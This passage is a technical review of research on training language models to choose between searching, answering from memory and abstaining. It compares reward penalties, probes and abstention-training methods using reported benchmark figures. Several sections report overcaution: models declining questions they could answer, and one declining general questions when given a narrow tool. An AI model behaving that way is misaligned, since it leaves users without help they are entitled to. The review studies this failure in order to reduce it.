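A model can learn to write a correct search request without learning when it needs one. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Toolformer's choices on T-REx and SMART's results on GSM8K show some selectivity about when to call a tool, but Toolformer stopped being selective when it made more calls, and SMART did little to reduce Llama's unnecessary calls on MATH.

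Part of the difficulty may be getting models to act on information they already have. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses a trained probe to decide when to search. On two sets of multi-step questions, HotPotQA and Bamboogle, this method was more accurate than all the methods it was compared with and made 50–54% fewer searches than the model made by default. The comparison is approximate because the probe and the other methods answered different numbers of test questions. On MuSiQue, where almost every question needs a search, another method cut more searches.

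Imitation can also serve as the first stage of training. *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback* (2023) trains a model to copy examples of tool use, then adjusts it based on the results of its tool calls, to teach it to use tools selectively. Gul and colleagues likewise use synthetic search examples only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

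## What happens when training puts a price on each search?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to search without labelled examples. But if the reward depends only on the outcome, the model has no reason to skip a search that might help. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way. By step 50 it searched in nearly every attempt, and by the end of training about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence to answer.

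An outcome reward doesn't guarantee good searches either. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, found that an agent with 3 billion parameters skipped the search, repeated a query or sent an invalid one in 23% of its attempts. They cut this to 7% by rewarding the agent first only for retrieving text that contained the answer, then only for answering correctly. They count answering without a search as a fault, but the rewards described below encourage it if the model knows the answer.

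### How the reward works

A pay-per-search reward gives less for a correct answer the more searches the model made, and nothing for a wrong answer. In the simplest version, one search multiplies the reward by a discount $d$ between 0 and 1, as in Ding and colleagues' PopQA experiment. If the model is right with probability $p$ from memory and $q$ after a search, it should skip the search when

$$p > dq$$

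Suppose that searching leads to the right answer 60% of the time. With a discount of 0.9, the model should answer from memory if it is more than 54% likely to be right. With a discount of 0.5, the threshold falls to 30%. Penalizing searches more heavily therefore reduces searching, but it also leads the model to answer from memory when it is less likely to be right. Unlike Ding and colleagues' model, this one isn't given the numbers and has to learn from its rewards.

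*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, 2025) introduced a reward of this kind, called OTC, and reports up to 68.3% fewer tool calls at comparable accuracy. *AdaTIR*, however, reports that OTC lowered accuracy by 14.2% in one mathematics test. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims with visual tools, a similar term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

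Gul and colleagues extend OTC in a method that shares its name with the television series in their example: MASH, for Modeling Abstention via Selective Help-seeking. Their reward is the product of two terms:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the search penalty, which depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Let $m$ be the number of searches in an attempt, and $n$ the fewest searches in any correct attempt. An attempt with $m = n$ keeps its full reward, and one with more searches loses some or all of it. The researchers tried three penalties:

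- Exponential decay sets $r_{\text{help}} = k^{\,m-n}$, with $k$ = 0.5 on Natural Questions and 0.8 on the other datasets.
- OTC uses $\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right)$ if $n = 0$ and $\sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m+n}\right)$ if $n > 0$. Here $c$ is the maximum number of searches, which was 5.
- OTC-Strict gives 0 to any attempt that searched if $n = 0$, and otherwise follows OTC.

Suppose the model tries the Pierce question eight times. In two attempts it searches once and finds Alda, in one it correctly guesses Alda, and in the other five it guesses wrong. The table shows the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages.

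| Penalty | Reward, correct guess | Reward, correct search | Advantage, correct guess | Advantage, correct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| OTC | 1 | 0.90 | +1.43 | +1.22 |
| Exponential decay | 1 | 0.50 | +2.12 | +0.71 |
| OTC-Strict | 1 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Under OTC-Strict, one lucky guess makes the two correct searches score the same as the five wrong guesses. If no guess had been right, $n$ would be 1 and the searches would keep their full reward under all three penalties. The model therefore loses no reward for searching once on questions it never gets right from memory.

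The strict penalty can also favour weak guesses over searches. In training, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. Suppose 15 of them answer from memory, and a search would lead to the right answer 60% of the time. In the remaining attempt, a guess with more than about an 11% chance of being right earns a higher average reward than a search.

### Practice with random numbers of searches

Before reinforcement learning, Gul and colleagues fine-tune the model on 1,000 example replies from each dataset. For each question, they randomly choose 0, 1 or 2 searches and have a 32-billion-parameter model write five replies that each use that many searches. They keep a correct reply or, if none is correct, the one with the shortest answer. About 35% of the examples end in a wrong answer.

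These examples teach the model how to search, but not when. After this warm start, the 3-billion-parameter model issued a search request for 66% of the Natural Questions items it had always answered incorrectly from memory, and for 65% of those it had always answered correctly. It has to learn to treat the two groups differently during reinforcement learning.

### Fewer searches at similar accuracy

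Gul and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on three datasets. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. Search-R1 has no search penalty.

| System | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.0% (0) | 26.5% (0) | 9.2% (0) |
| Search-R1 | 57.3% (1.00) | 56.3% (3.00) | 45.4% (3.00) |
| OTC without warm start | 58.9% (1.00) | 44.8% (0.81) | 39.6% (1.57) |
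| MASH with OTC | 59.8% (1.00) | 55.4% (1.14) | 46.0% (1.60) |
| MASH with exponential decay | 54.4% (0.65) | 53.8% (1.07) | 44.3% (1.53) |
| MASH with OTC-Strict | 56.4% (0.64) | 53.3% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.64) |

On Natural Questions, strict MASH came within a percentage point of Search-R1's accuracy with about a third fewer searches. It answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57.4% of those right. The model trained without a search tool got 26% of all questions right, so MASH chose fairly well which questions to answer from memory.

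Strict MASH answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57% of those right. It was right on 55.8% of the questions for which it searched once. Gul and colleagues take the similar accuracy as a sign that the model searches when it doesn't know. But searching might still have helped with the questions it answered from memory. MASH with the milder OTC penalty searched for almost every question and scored 3.4 points higher overall. If that whole difference came from the questions strict MASH answered from memory, searching would have raised accuracy on them from 57% to about 67%.

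On HotPotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, Search-R1 used all three of its permitted searches every time. The warm start mattered more here than the choice of penalty. With OTC but no warm start, the model searched once for 80% of the HotPotQA questions and got 40% of those right. After the warm start, it searched once for 42% of the questions and got 58% of those right, and it searched at least twice for 35% and got 45% of those right.

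### Reading a search request as an abstention

Gul and colleagues then removed the search tool, counted each search request as an abstention, and compared MASH with models they had trained to abstain using Yang and colleagues' two main methods and DPO. All the models were trained from the same base model on the same questions. Unlike MASH, these other methods require quizzing the model to find out what it knows. In the table of results on Natural Questions, "unknown" questions are those the base model got wrong in all ten tries, and "known" questions are those it got right every time.

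| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH with OTC | 0.1% | 53.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| MASH with OTC-Strict | 20.9% | 57.4% | 85.4% | 19.3% |
| Yang et al., one label per question | 21.7% | 43.3% | 67.7% | 19.6% |
| Yang et al., one label per reply | 14.7% | 54.8% | 87.9% | 35.8% |
| DPO | 22.3% | 56.2% | 84.5% | 12.9% |

Strict MASH did about as well as DPO but abstained slightly more often on known questions. That difference was larger on HotPotQA, where MASH abstained on 31% of the known questions and DPO on 12%, though a larger share of MASH's answers were correct (59.9% against 53.1%). When the researchers tested the HotPotQA models on TriviaQA, DPO answered 41.6% of the questions correctly and MASH 30.5%. MASH reached 67.6% when it could use its search tool again.

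The first row of the table shows that a model may search even when it knows the answer. This is worthwhile if the penalty for searching is very small. With a discount of 0.99, a model that is 95% likely to be right should still search if doing so would raise that to 98%. The OTC penalty was too mild on Natural Questions, so the model learned to search every time. Without the tool, it abstained on almost every question, including those it knew the answer to.

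A high price makes the model search less often and guess more. No price can make the model as cautious as some uses require. A correct answer after a search never earns more than 1, so the threshold for answering from memory cannot rise above $q$, the accuracy after searching. On Natural Questions, $q$ was below 60%, and a threshold of 60% corresponds to an error penalty λ of about 1.5. At λ = 3, strict MASH would score about −26 per 100 questions and DPO about −30, both worse than abstaining every time.

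The underlying problem is that a wrong guess earns 0, the same as an unsuccessful search. On questions that searching almost never settles, $q$ is close to 0, and so is the threshold for guessing. These include questions with a false premise or no known answer, where the model should abstain. All the training questions in these experiments had answers, so the model never learned from the reward to ask for help on questions without answers.

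Gul and colleagues tested whether a better search tool would give a cleaner signal by replacing the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer. Under all three penalties and on all three datasets, the model instead learned within 50 training steps to ask for help every time. They point out that this set-up is equivalent to training abstention directly with reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining lies between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer.

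### Why models end up always or never searching

A model that always asked the perfect helper could have got a higher reward by answering from memory when it knew the answer. GRPO didn't find this better policy because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, as happens when every attempt asks once and gets the correct answer. A penalty for searching changes the model's behaviour only if some attempts in the group search less than others. Once the model stops trying to answer from memory, nothing in its rewards trains it to start again.

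When a model stops searching entirely, the decline tends to begin earlier in training. An untrained model writes poor queries and uses the results badly, so its searches add little to its reward at first. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty at this stage can teach the model to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for. When Gul and colleagues skipped the warm start, OTC-Strict reduced searches to zero on HotPotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Accuracy fell to 27.0% and 10.4%, about the same as for a model with no search tool. Exponential decay led to no searches on 2WikiMultihopQA and one search per question on Natural Questions.

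The warm start prevented most of these failures, presumably by keeping attempts with different numbers of searches in each group. It isn't always necessary, since OTC-Strict without a warm start produced a selective model on Natural Questions that got 52.4% right with 0.49 searches per question. Even with a warm start, the model still always searched both under the milder OTC penalty and with the perfect helper.

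Lowering the penalty for each search doesn't reliably weaken its effect. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct and four of them searched once. If a correct answer earns 1 without a search and 0.95 with one, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the searching attempts an advantage of −1 and the others +1. The advantages are the same if a searched answer earns 0.5. So on questions that the model gets right with or without searching, even a tiny penalty discourages searching as strongly as a large one. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for the weights in their own reward.

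### Prices that follow the model's knowledge

Tang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for searching to their outcome reward. Accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250 as searches fell sharply. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Tang and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty cannot adjust as the model's knowledge changes, and ends up suppressing searches the model needs.

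The growth in knowledge cannot explain the collapse by itself, because it means the model needs fewer searches as training goes on. A more likely cause is that the penalty also applied to the roughly three quarters of questions that still required a search.

Their own method, SAAS, charges only for searches that look unnecessary. At each training step, the current model makes one group of attempts at a question with search and another without. The price then depends on the results:

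- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs a fixed amount.
- If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, the model pays only for searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalty for each search applies only to fully correct answers, so skipping a search doesn't raise the reward for a wrong answer. The model first trains on answer quality alone, and the penalty begins when its results on a validation set stop improving.

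Averaged over seven datasets, a 3-billion-parameter SAAS model got 45.8% right with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. Accuracy fell to 40.9% when the search penalty applied from the start of training, and to 42.8% when the labels came from the original model instead of the current one. The second drop is better evidence than the collapse that tracking the model's knowledge helps. But the 7-billion-parameter version still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1.

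Search-G1 estimates the model's knowledge from its internal activity instead of from a second group of attempts. One probe predicts $b$, the chance that the model can answer without searching. Another predicts $e$, the chance that its answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved text. A correct answer then earns

$$1 + \alpha b \quad \text{without a search}$$

$$1 + w\,e\,(1-b) - \eta\,c \quad \text{with a search}$$

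where α, $w$ and η are fixed weights, and $c$ is 1 if the model searched more than once and 0 otherwise. The first search is free, and any number of repeats costs the same. A searched answer gets a large bonus only if the model needed the search and its answer depended on the results.

The probes must be refitted regularly because training changes the activity they read. Cheng and colleagues refit them every 25 updates, using 300 separate questions. When they left the probes unchanged, the one that predicts $b$ had fallen to chance level by update 150 in the smaller of their two models, with an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.79 after refitting. Even so, the trained agent's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell only from 36.8% to 35.7%, while its searches rose from 2.81 to 3.23 per question.

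In the same experiment, removing the penalty for repeated searches raised the average to 3.58 searches and lowered accuracy to 33.8%. A penalty can therefore improve answers as well as reduce the number of searches. On Natural Questions, the full method got 45.3% right with 2.09 searches per question, compared with 35.2% and 3.28 for Search-R1 in the same set-up. Search counts from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Cheng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter version of SAAS searched 2.12 times per question on this dataset, whereas Tang and colleagues report 0.72.

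### Deciding before answering

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the decision to search as a separate task instead of penalising each search. In the first stage, the model practises each question under two prompts, one that tells it to answer from memory and one that lets it search. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer under either prompt. The researchers then test the trained model several times on each question without search, and label the question "yes" if it is right at least half the time and "no" otherwise. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it knows enough to answer, and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label. When the model is in use, its verdict determines which of the two prompts it gets.

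For comparison, other models were trained with a reward for correct answers that fell by 0.05 with each search. The table gives averages over seven datasets for two 3-billion-parameter models. "From memory" is the accuracy on questions for which the model did not search.

| Training | Qwen2.5, all questions | Qwen2.5, from memory | Llama 3.2, all questions | Llama 3.2, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
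| Search-R1 | 38.1% | (almost always searches) | 40.7% | (almost always searches) |
| 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 36.1% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 53.0% |

Even this small deduction made the models skip many searches they needed, as expected from how GRPO rescales rewards. AdaSearch skipped fewer needed searches and still made 34% to 38% fewer searches overall than Search-R1, but its accuracy was about 2 points lower.

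A variant that trained both tasks together and relabelled the questions at every step was slightly less accurate than the two-stage version, at 35.2% for Qwen and 37.7% for Llama. AdaSearch makes its labels after the first stage, when the model has already done most of its learning, so they have less time to go out of date. This may explain the apparent conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that fresh labels helped.

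The cut-off for a "yes" label affects how often the model searches, as a search price does, but its meaning is clearer. When Lin and colleagues raised it above 50%, the model searched more and its accuracy rose. The cut-off doesn't depend on how good the search tool is, whereas the threshold created by a search price does. A developer could therefore, in principle, set the cut-off at 75% for an error penalty of λ = 3 and treat "no" as an abstention when there is no tool. The model would also have to judge its own knowledge well enough for the accuracy of its answers from memory to meet the cut-off. With the cut-off at 50%, Qwen's answers from memory were right only 45% of the time, although part of the shortfall may come from the labels, which accepted looser matches to the correct answer than the final test did.

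## How does abstention training change a model that can also search?

In AdaSearch, a judgment that the model doesn't know enough to answer can lead to a search or, if the model has no search tool, to an abstention. Most abstention training covers only the case without a tool, because the quizzes used to decide which questions get an "I don't know" label usually involve no tool or retrieved text. If a model doesn't know who played Benjamin Pierce on television, the right response depends on whether it has a tool or retrieved text to draw on.

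| Situation | Right response |
|---|---|
| No search tool and no retrieved text | "I don't know" |
| A search tool that it has not yet used | A search request |
| The series' cast list in its context | "Alan Alda" |
| Passages about the film only, and no searches left | "I don't know" |

A label of "I don't know" from a quiz without tools is correct in only two of these four situations.

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) give figures that show how common the mismatch can be. They retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each of 3,610 Natural Questions items. Llama 2 7B could not reliably answer 3,366 of the questions from memory, but the passages contained the answer to 2,125 of those, or 63%. "I don't know" would be the wrong label for all 2,125 when the model has the passages in its context. The corresponding share was 55% on TriviaQA and 50% on WebQuestions.

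Labels based only on the passages have the opposite fault, because they would train the 13-billion-parameter version to decline 1,978 TriviaQA questions that it could answer from memory. An instruction to answer only from the supplied context can have a similar effect. Models given this instruction in *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test built from the update history of the game Minecraft, declined many answerable questions.

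Because of this mismatch, a model might output "I don't know" instead of searching, ignore a passage that contains the answer and give a wrong one from memory, or decline to answer even though the search succeeded.

### Abstaining with the answer in the context

Zhou and colleagues tested how abstention training affects a model that receives retrieved passages. They sorted questions into four grades by how reliably the model answered them without passages, using 16 sampled replies and its single most probable one. They decided that the model should answer questions in the top two grades and abstain on the rest. They then tested it with no passages, with ten irrelevant passages, and with one supportive passage among nine irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages were hard to dismiss because they resembled the question.

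Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of training. Their version of R-Tuning uses questions without passages and sets "I don't know" as the target when the model lacks the answer. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training prompts, and they tried four versions:

- "Irrelevant only" has the model give the answer if it knows it and "I don't know" otherwise.
- "Supportive only" always has the correct answer as the target.
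- "Both" puts supportive and irrelevant passages in the same prompt, again with the correct answer as the target.
- "Mixed" combines the training examples from "irrelevant only" and "both".

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Over-abstention is the share of questions the model should have answered from memory but declined to answer. The published rates are consistent with a test of 300 questions, so the last three columns give the rates as counts.

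| Training | Over-abstention, no passages | Over-abstention, irrelevant passages | Correct, with a supportive passage | Wrong, with a supportive passage | Abstained, with a supportive passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 259 | 41 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 238 | 41 | 21 |
| Irrelevant only | 3.9% | 27.0% | 193 | 38 | 69 |
| Supportive only | 0% | 0% | 248 | 52 | 0 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 246 | 54 | 0 |
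| Mixed | 0% | 2.0% | 248 | 52 | 0 |

Irrelevant passages made even the original model decline to answer more than a third of the questions it knew, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context fine-tuning reduces over-abstention. However, the "supportive only" and "both" models did this by never abstaining. With ten irrelevant passages, the "both" model got 129 questions right and 171 wrong. The "irrelevant only" model got 100 right and 73 wrong and abstained on 127, so it would score higher at λ = 1.

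The same "irrelevant only" model did worst when a passage contained the answer. It gave 66 fewer correct answers than the original model and only 3 fewer wrong ones. It saw no useful passages in this training, so it probably learned to decide whether to answer based on its memory alone. The R-Tuning model gave 21 fewer correct answers than the original and just as many wrong ones. Neither kind of training increased errors, so the models lost correct answers by declining to answer, and there is little sign that they had begun to prefer false memories to the passage.

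Zhou and colleagues' own scores understate this loss. They acknowledge that they did not relabel the questions when they added a supportive passage, so declining a question that the model could not answer from memory still counted as correct. The "irrelevant only" model scored 78.7% this way, but it correctly answered only 64.3% of the questions.

### Rewards that take the passages into account

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels by scoring what the model does with the passages it has. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains with GRPO, scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

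Suppose the model attempts the Pierce question eight times without passages, answering correctly once and wrongly five times, and abstaining twice. The mean reward is −0.5, and each abstention gets an advantage of +0.71. With the cast list in its context, the model might answer correctly five times and wrongly once, and abstain twice. The mean reward is then +0.5, and each abstention gets an advantage of −0.71. Training therefore encourages abstention without the cast list and discourages it with the list. Wei and colleagues say abstention is penalised whenever the group contains a correct attempt, but under their formula this happens only if correct attempts outnumber wrong ones.

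They trained on one question set, CRAG, and tested on it and three others. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B, and the abstention rates were calculated from the other two figures. "Correctness only" is reinforcement learning that gives an abstention the same −1 reward as a wrong answer.

| Training | Passages | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
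| R-Tuning | No | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Correctness only | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | Yes | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Correctness only | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When given retrieved passages, a model trained with TruthRL gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers than one trained only for correctness, but also 28.9 points fewer wrong answers. It therefore scores higher if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, is above about 0.27.

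R-Tuning did better in Wei and colleagues' test than in Zhou and colleagues' test. With passages, it abstained far less often and was slightly more accurate than the original model. This may be because Wei and colleagues labelled a question "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled replies were wrong. They also don't state whether they trained a separate model for use with passages. If they did, the training already accounted for retrieved text, and the results don't show how a model trained to abstain without passages behaves when it later receives them.

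Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels to the reward. On questions that the original model had never answered correctly, abstaining earned 1 and every other response, even a correct answer, earned −1. The average score with passages (correct answers minus wrong ones) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that did not keep up with what the model had learned.

### Does abstention training stop a model from searching?

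There is little direct evidence on this question. Zhou et al. and Wei et al. both gave their models the passages, so the models never had to decide whether to search.

A pilot experiment on safety refusals gives some indirect evidence. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful replies. None of the examples contained a tool. The researchers then asked each model to summarise a web page, which it had to fetch with a tool call. Before the fine-tuning, the models made the call 95% to 100% of the time.

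After abstention training, Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 3 and Mistral Nemo still called the tool 94.9% to 99.0% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B fell to 80.7%. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool, and Qwen2.5 7B produced repeated tool-call markers.

Training a model to decline in words can therefore leave its tool use almost intact, but a model can also stop using tools entirely after such training. The refusals may not have caused that loss, because the ordinary training examples also showed replies without tools. Nawal and colleagues tested one training recipe, with one run per model. Refusing a harmful request is also different from admitting ignorance, so a model trained to say "I don't know" might behave differently.

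A model that learned to abstain without tools might also stop abstaining once a tool is added to the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on such questions fell to zero. By contrast, the model in *Abstain-R1* (2026) abstained more reliably on two sets of questions not seen in training. Learned abstention can thus carry over to new questions, but it may depend on the wording of the prompt.

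Offering a model a tool can make it decline to answer, even without abstention training. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, first without tools and then with a related tool that could not supply the answers. For example, they asked which planet is closest to the Sun while offering a tool for looking up astronomical data. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

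Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. It correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0% but called the tool 76% of the time, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its failures. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected.

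These tools had narrow functions, and a general search tool might not have the same effect. Still, if an abstention-trained model declines more questions after receiving a tool, the training may not be the cause. To check, researchers would need to give the original model the same tool and compare the two.

Paturi and colleagues recovered many of the lost answers with a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit which questions the model may answer. The instruction raised the share of correct answers by 28 to 46 percentage points for the four models that had lost the most. But with the instruction, GPT-OSS 20B used its tool on only 72.4% of the questions that required it, down from 94.4%.

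### Matching the training to the situation

The most direct remedy is to replace "I don't know" with a search request in training examples where a tool is available, as *When to Retrieve* does. MASH does the reverse and treats search requests as abstentions when there is no tool. Relabelling should exclude questions that no search can answer. The model also needs examples of abstaining after a failed search, since training only on searching can weaken abstention.

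The model must also learn when to trust the retrieved text. Sun and colleagues' method, Divide-Then-Align, builds 10,000 preference pairs for DPO, with the better response determined by both the model's memory and the passages:

| Who has the answer | Better response | Worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Model only | The correct answer | "I don't know", or a wrong answer based on the passages |
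| Passages only | The correct answer | "I don't know", or a wrong answer given with or without the passages |
| Neither | "I don't know" | A wrong answer, or the correct answer |

When neither source has the answer, the method treats even the correct answer as worse than abstaining, to discourage lucky guesses. Sun and colleagues started from models that other researchers had trained to answer despite irrelevant passages. Models trained with two of these earlier methods, RAAT and Ret-Robust, never abstained in the tests. After the new training, three Llama models answered correctly or properly abstained on 64.1% to 65.5% of questions.

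Zhou and colleagues' "mixed" training also combined useful and useless passages, but the resulting model abstained on only 18 of 300 questions when all ten passages were irrelevant, so combining the two kinds of passage may not be enough to teach abstention. Sun and colleagues also control the share of examples that teach abstention, and in their preference pairs they mark "I don't know" as the worse response when the passages contain the answer.

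A system can also check how the passages affect the model's uncertainty when it is in use. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, then had it answer from memory, answer from the passages or abstain. With ten irrelevant passages, this method cut the "irrelevant only" model's over-abstention to 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for a single uncertainty threshold. The method requires running the model with and without the passages and choosing thresholds on separate questions.

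Trainers can also vary tool access, so that the same unknown question appears with a search tool, without one, and after the last permitted search. Ross and colleagues partly varied access in When2Call by including examples without tools, but all of their questions required a tool. Sun and colleagues supplied passages with every question. Neither study shows whether one model can learn all four responses to the Pierce question. To test this, researchers would need to give a model the same search tool before and after abstention training, and count separately how often it searches for answers it lacks and how often it declines when the results contain the answer.

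## How much coverage does search recover, and how much abstention is lost?

In the hypothetical test at the start, a search tool turned 18 of the model's 31 abstentions into correct answers and 8 into errors, and left 5 as abstentions. To draw up the same account for a real model, researchers have to record its response to every question both with and without search. If $c$ abstentions become correct answers and $w$ become errors, search has recovered coverage on $c+w$ questions. Leaving aside the cost of searching, the exchange is worthwhile when

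$$c > \lambda w$$

When a question has no correct direct answer, $c$ is zero and every abstention that search removes becomes an error.

Few experiments report these counts. The MASH model of Gul and colleagues comes closest, because its search requests serve as abstentions when it has no tool. On Natural Questions, the strict version requested a search for about 64 of every 100 questions, all of which had answers. With the tool, it got about 36 of those 64 right and 28 wrong, so searching is better than abstaining there if λ is below about 1.3.

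Most studies publish only totals. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 500 questions from MuSiQue, first from memory and then with the passages that come with each question. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Mistral 7B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 33 | 318 | 149 |
| With passages | 144 | 297 | 59 |

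With retrieval, at least 90 abstentions became answers, but the totals give only the net effect, so we can't tell how many of those answers were correct. All 90 could be correct, with the retrieved passages also correcting 21 earlier errors, or all 90 could be wrong, with the passages correcting 111 earlier errors.

### Gains and losses by type of question

Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, first without search and then with up to 10 Wikipedia searches per question. They report that search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowered correct abstention by 12.8%, both in relative terms. Based on the averages given earlier, accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points and correct abstention fell by 7.0 points. Tokens Per Correctness, the number of tokens used per correct response, doubled.

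The published average for correct abstention without search is 54.7%, but the individual models' results average 53.6%, so the loss is closer to 6 points. Nearly two thirds of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly.

The next table separates the types of question. The accuracy column covers the answerable questions paired with each type.

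| Type | Accuracy on answerable questions, nine models | Correct abstention, nine models | Correct abstention, without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Underspecified | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |

Without Hermes3-3B, search made almost no difference to abstention on questions whose answers nobody knows. Xie and colleagues describe the loss of abstention as worst for underspecified questions, which is true relative to the starting level. But abstention fell by more percentage points on false-premise questions across all nine models, and by about the same amount on both types when Hermes3-3B is excluded. The models already answered nearly three quarters of the underspecified questions without search, so search did not cause most of those errors.

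With search, the eight models averaged 69 more correct answers and 17 fewer correct abstentions. Including Hermes3-3B changes these averages to 74 and 38. On unanswerable questions, a net loss of one abstention means one more error. On answerable questions, the published accuracy figures don't separate errors from abstentions, so they don't show how many of the 69 additional correct answers replaced an "I don't know".

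Part of the loss in abstention may come from how responses are graded. The judge's instructions allow an expression of uncertainty to count as abstention, but for responses with search, they exclude those that mention doubts and still answer. The same hedged reply could therefore count as abstention without search but not with it.

The prompt also affected abstention more than the search tool did. For six of the models, adding search lowered correct abstention from 52.5% to 50.2%. Briefly telling them that the question might be unanswerable then raised it to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Without that instruction, replacing Wikipedia with live web search raised the six models' accuracy slightly, to 72.3%, but lowered correct abstention to 46.5%.

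### When retrieval exposes a gap

Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval usually makes models abstain more often when they should. They used 300 unanswerable questions about additions to Minecraft that the game's wiki documented only after 31 March 2025. The system can retrieve only from earlier versions of the wiki, so the answers are missing from its sources and, as far as the researchers could check, from what the models learned in training. Another 700 questions can be answered from the older pages.

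They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without written-out reasoning before the answer, for 40 configurations. In the first retrieval condition, the system fetched five passages once. In the second, the model could trigger up to two more rounds of retrieval if it judged the passages insufficient.

| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
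| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval raised correct abstention by a statistically significant amount in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it significantly in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so on average the rise in correct abstention did not come from declining questions indiscriminately.

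A model makes a premise denial when it claims that something in the question does not exist but has no way to know. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older wiki pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer, which counts as correct abstention. Qwen3 32B asserted that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so provided 0 points. An item missing from an old wiki may still be in the current game, so a program or user relying on this reply would be misled.

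In Xie and colleagues' test, by contrast, a model that correctly rejects the premise that tigers lay eggs is counted as abstaining. If premise denials counted as abstentions in the Minecraft test too, the averages would be roughly 50% without retrieval, 70% after one round and 64% with further rounds. Retrieval would still help, but by about half as much.

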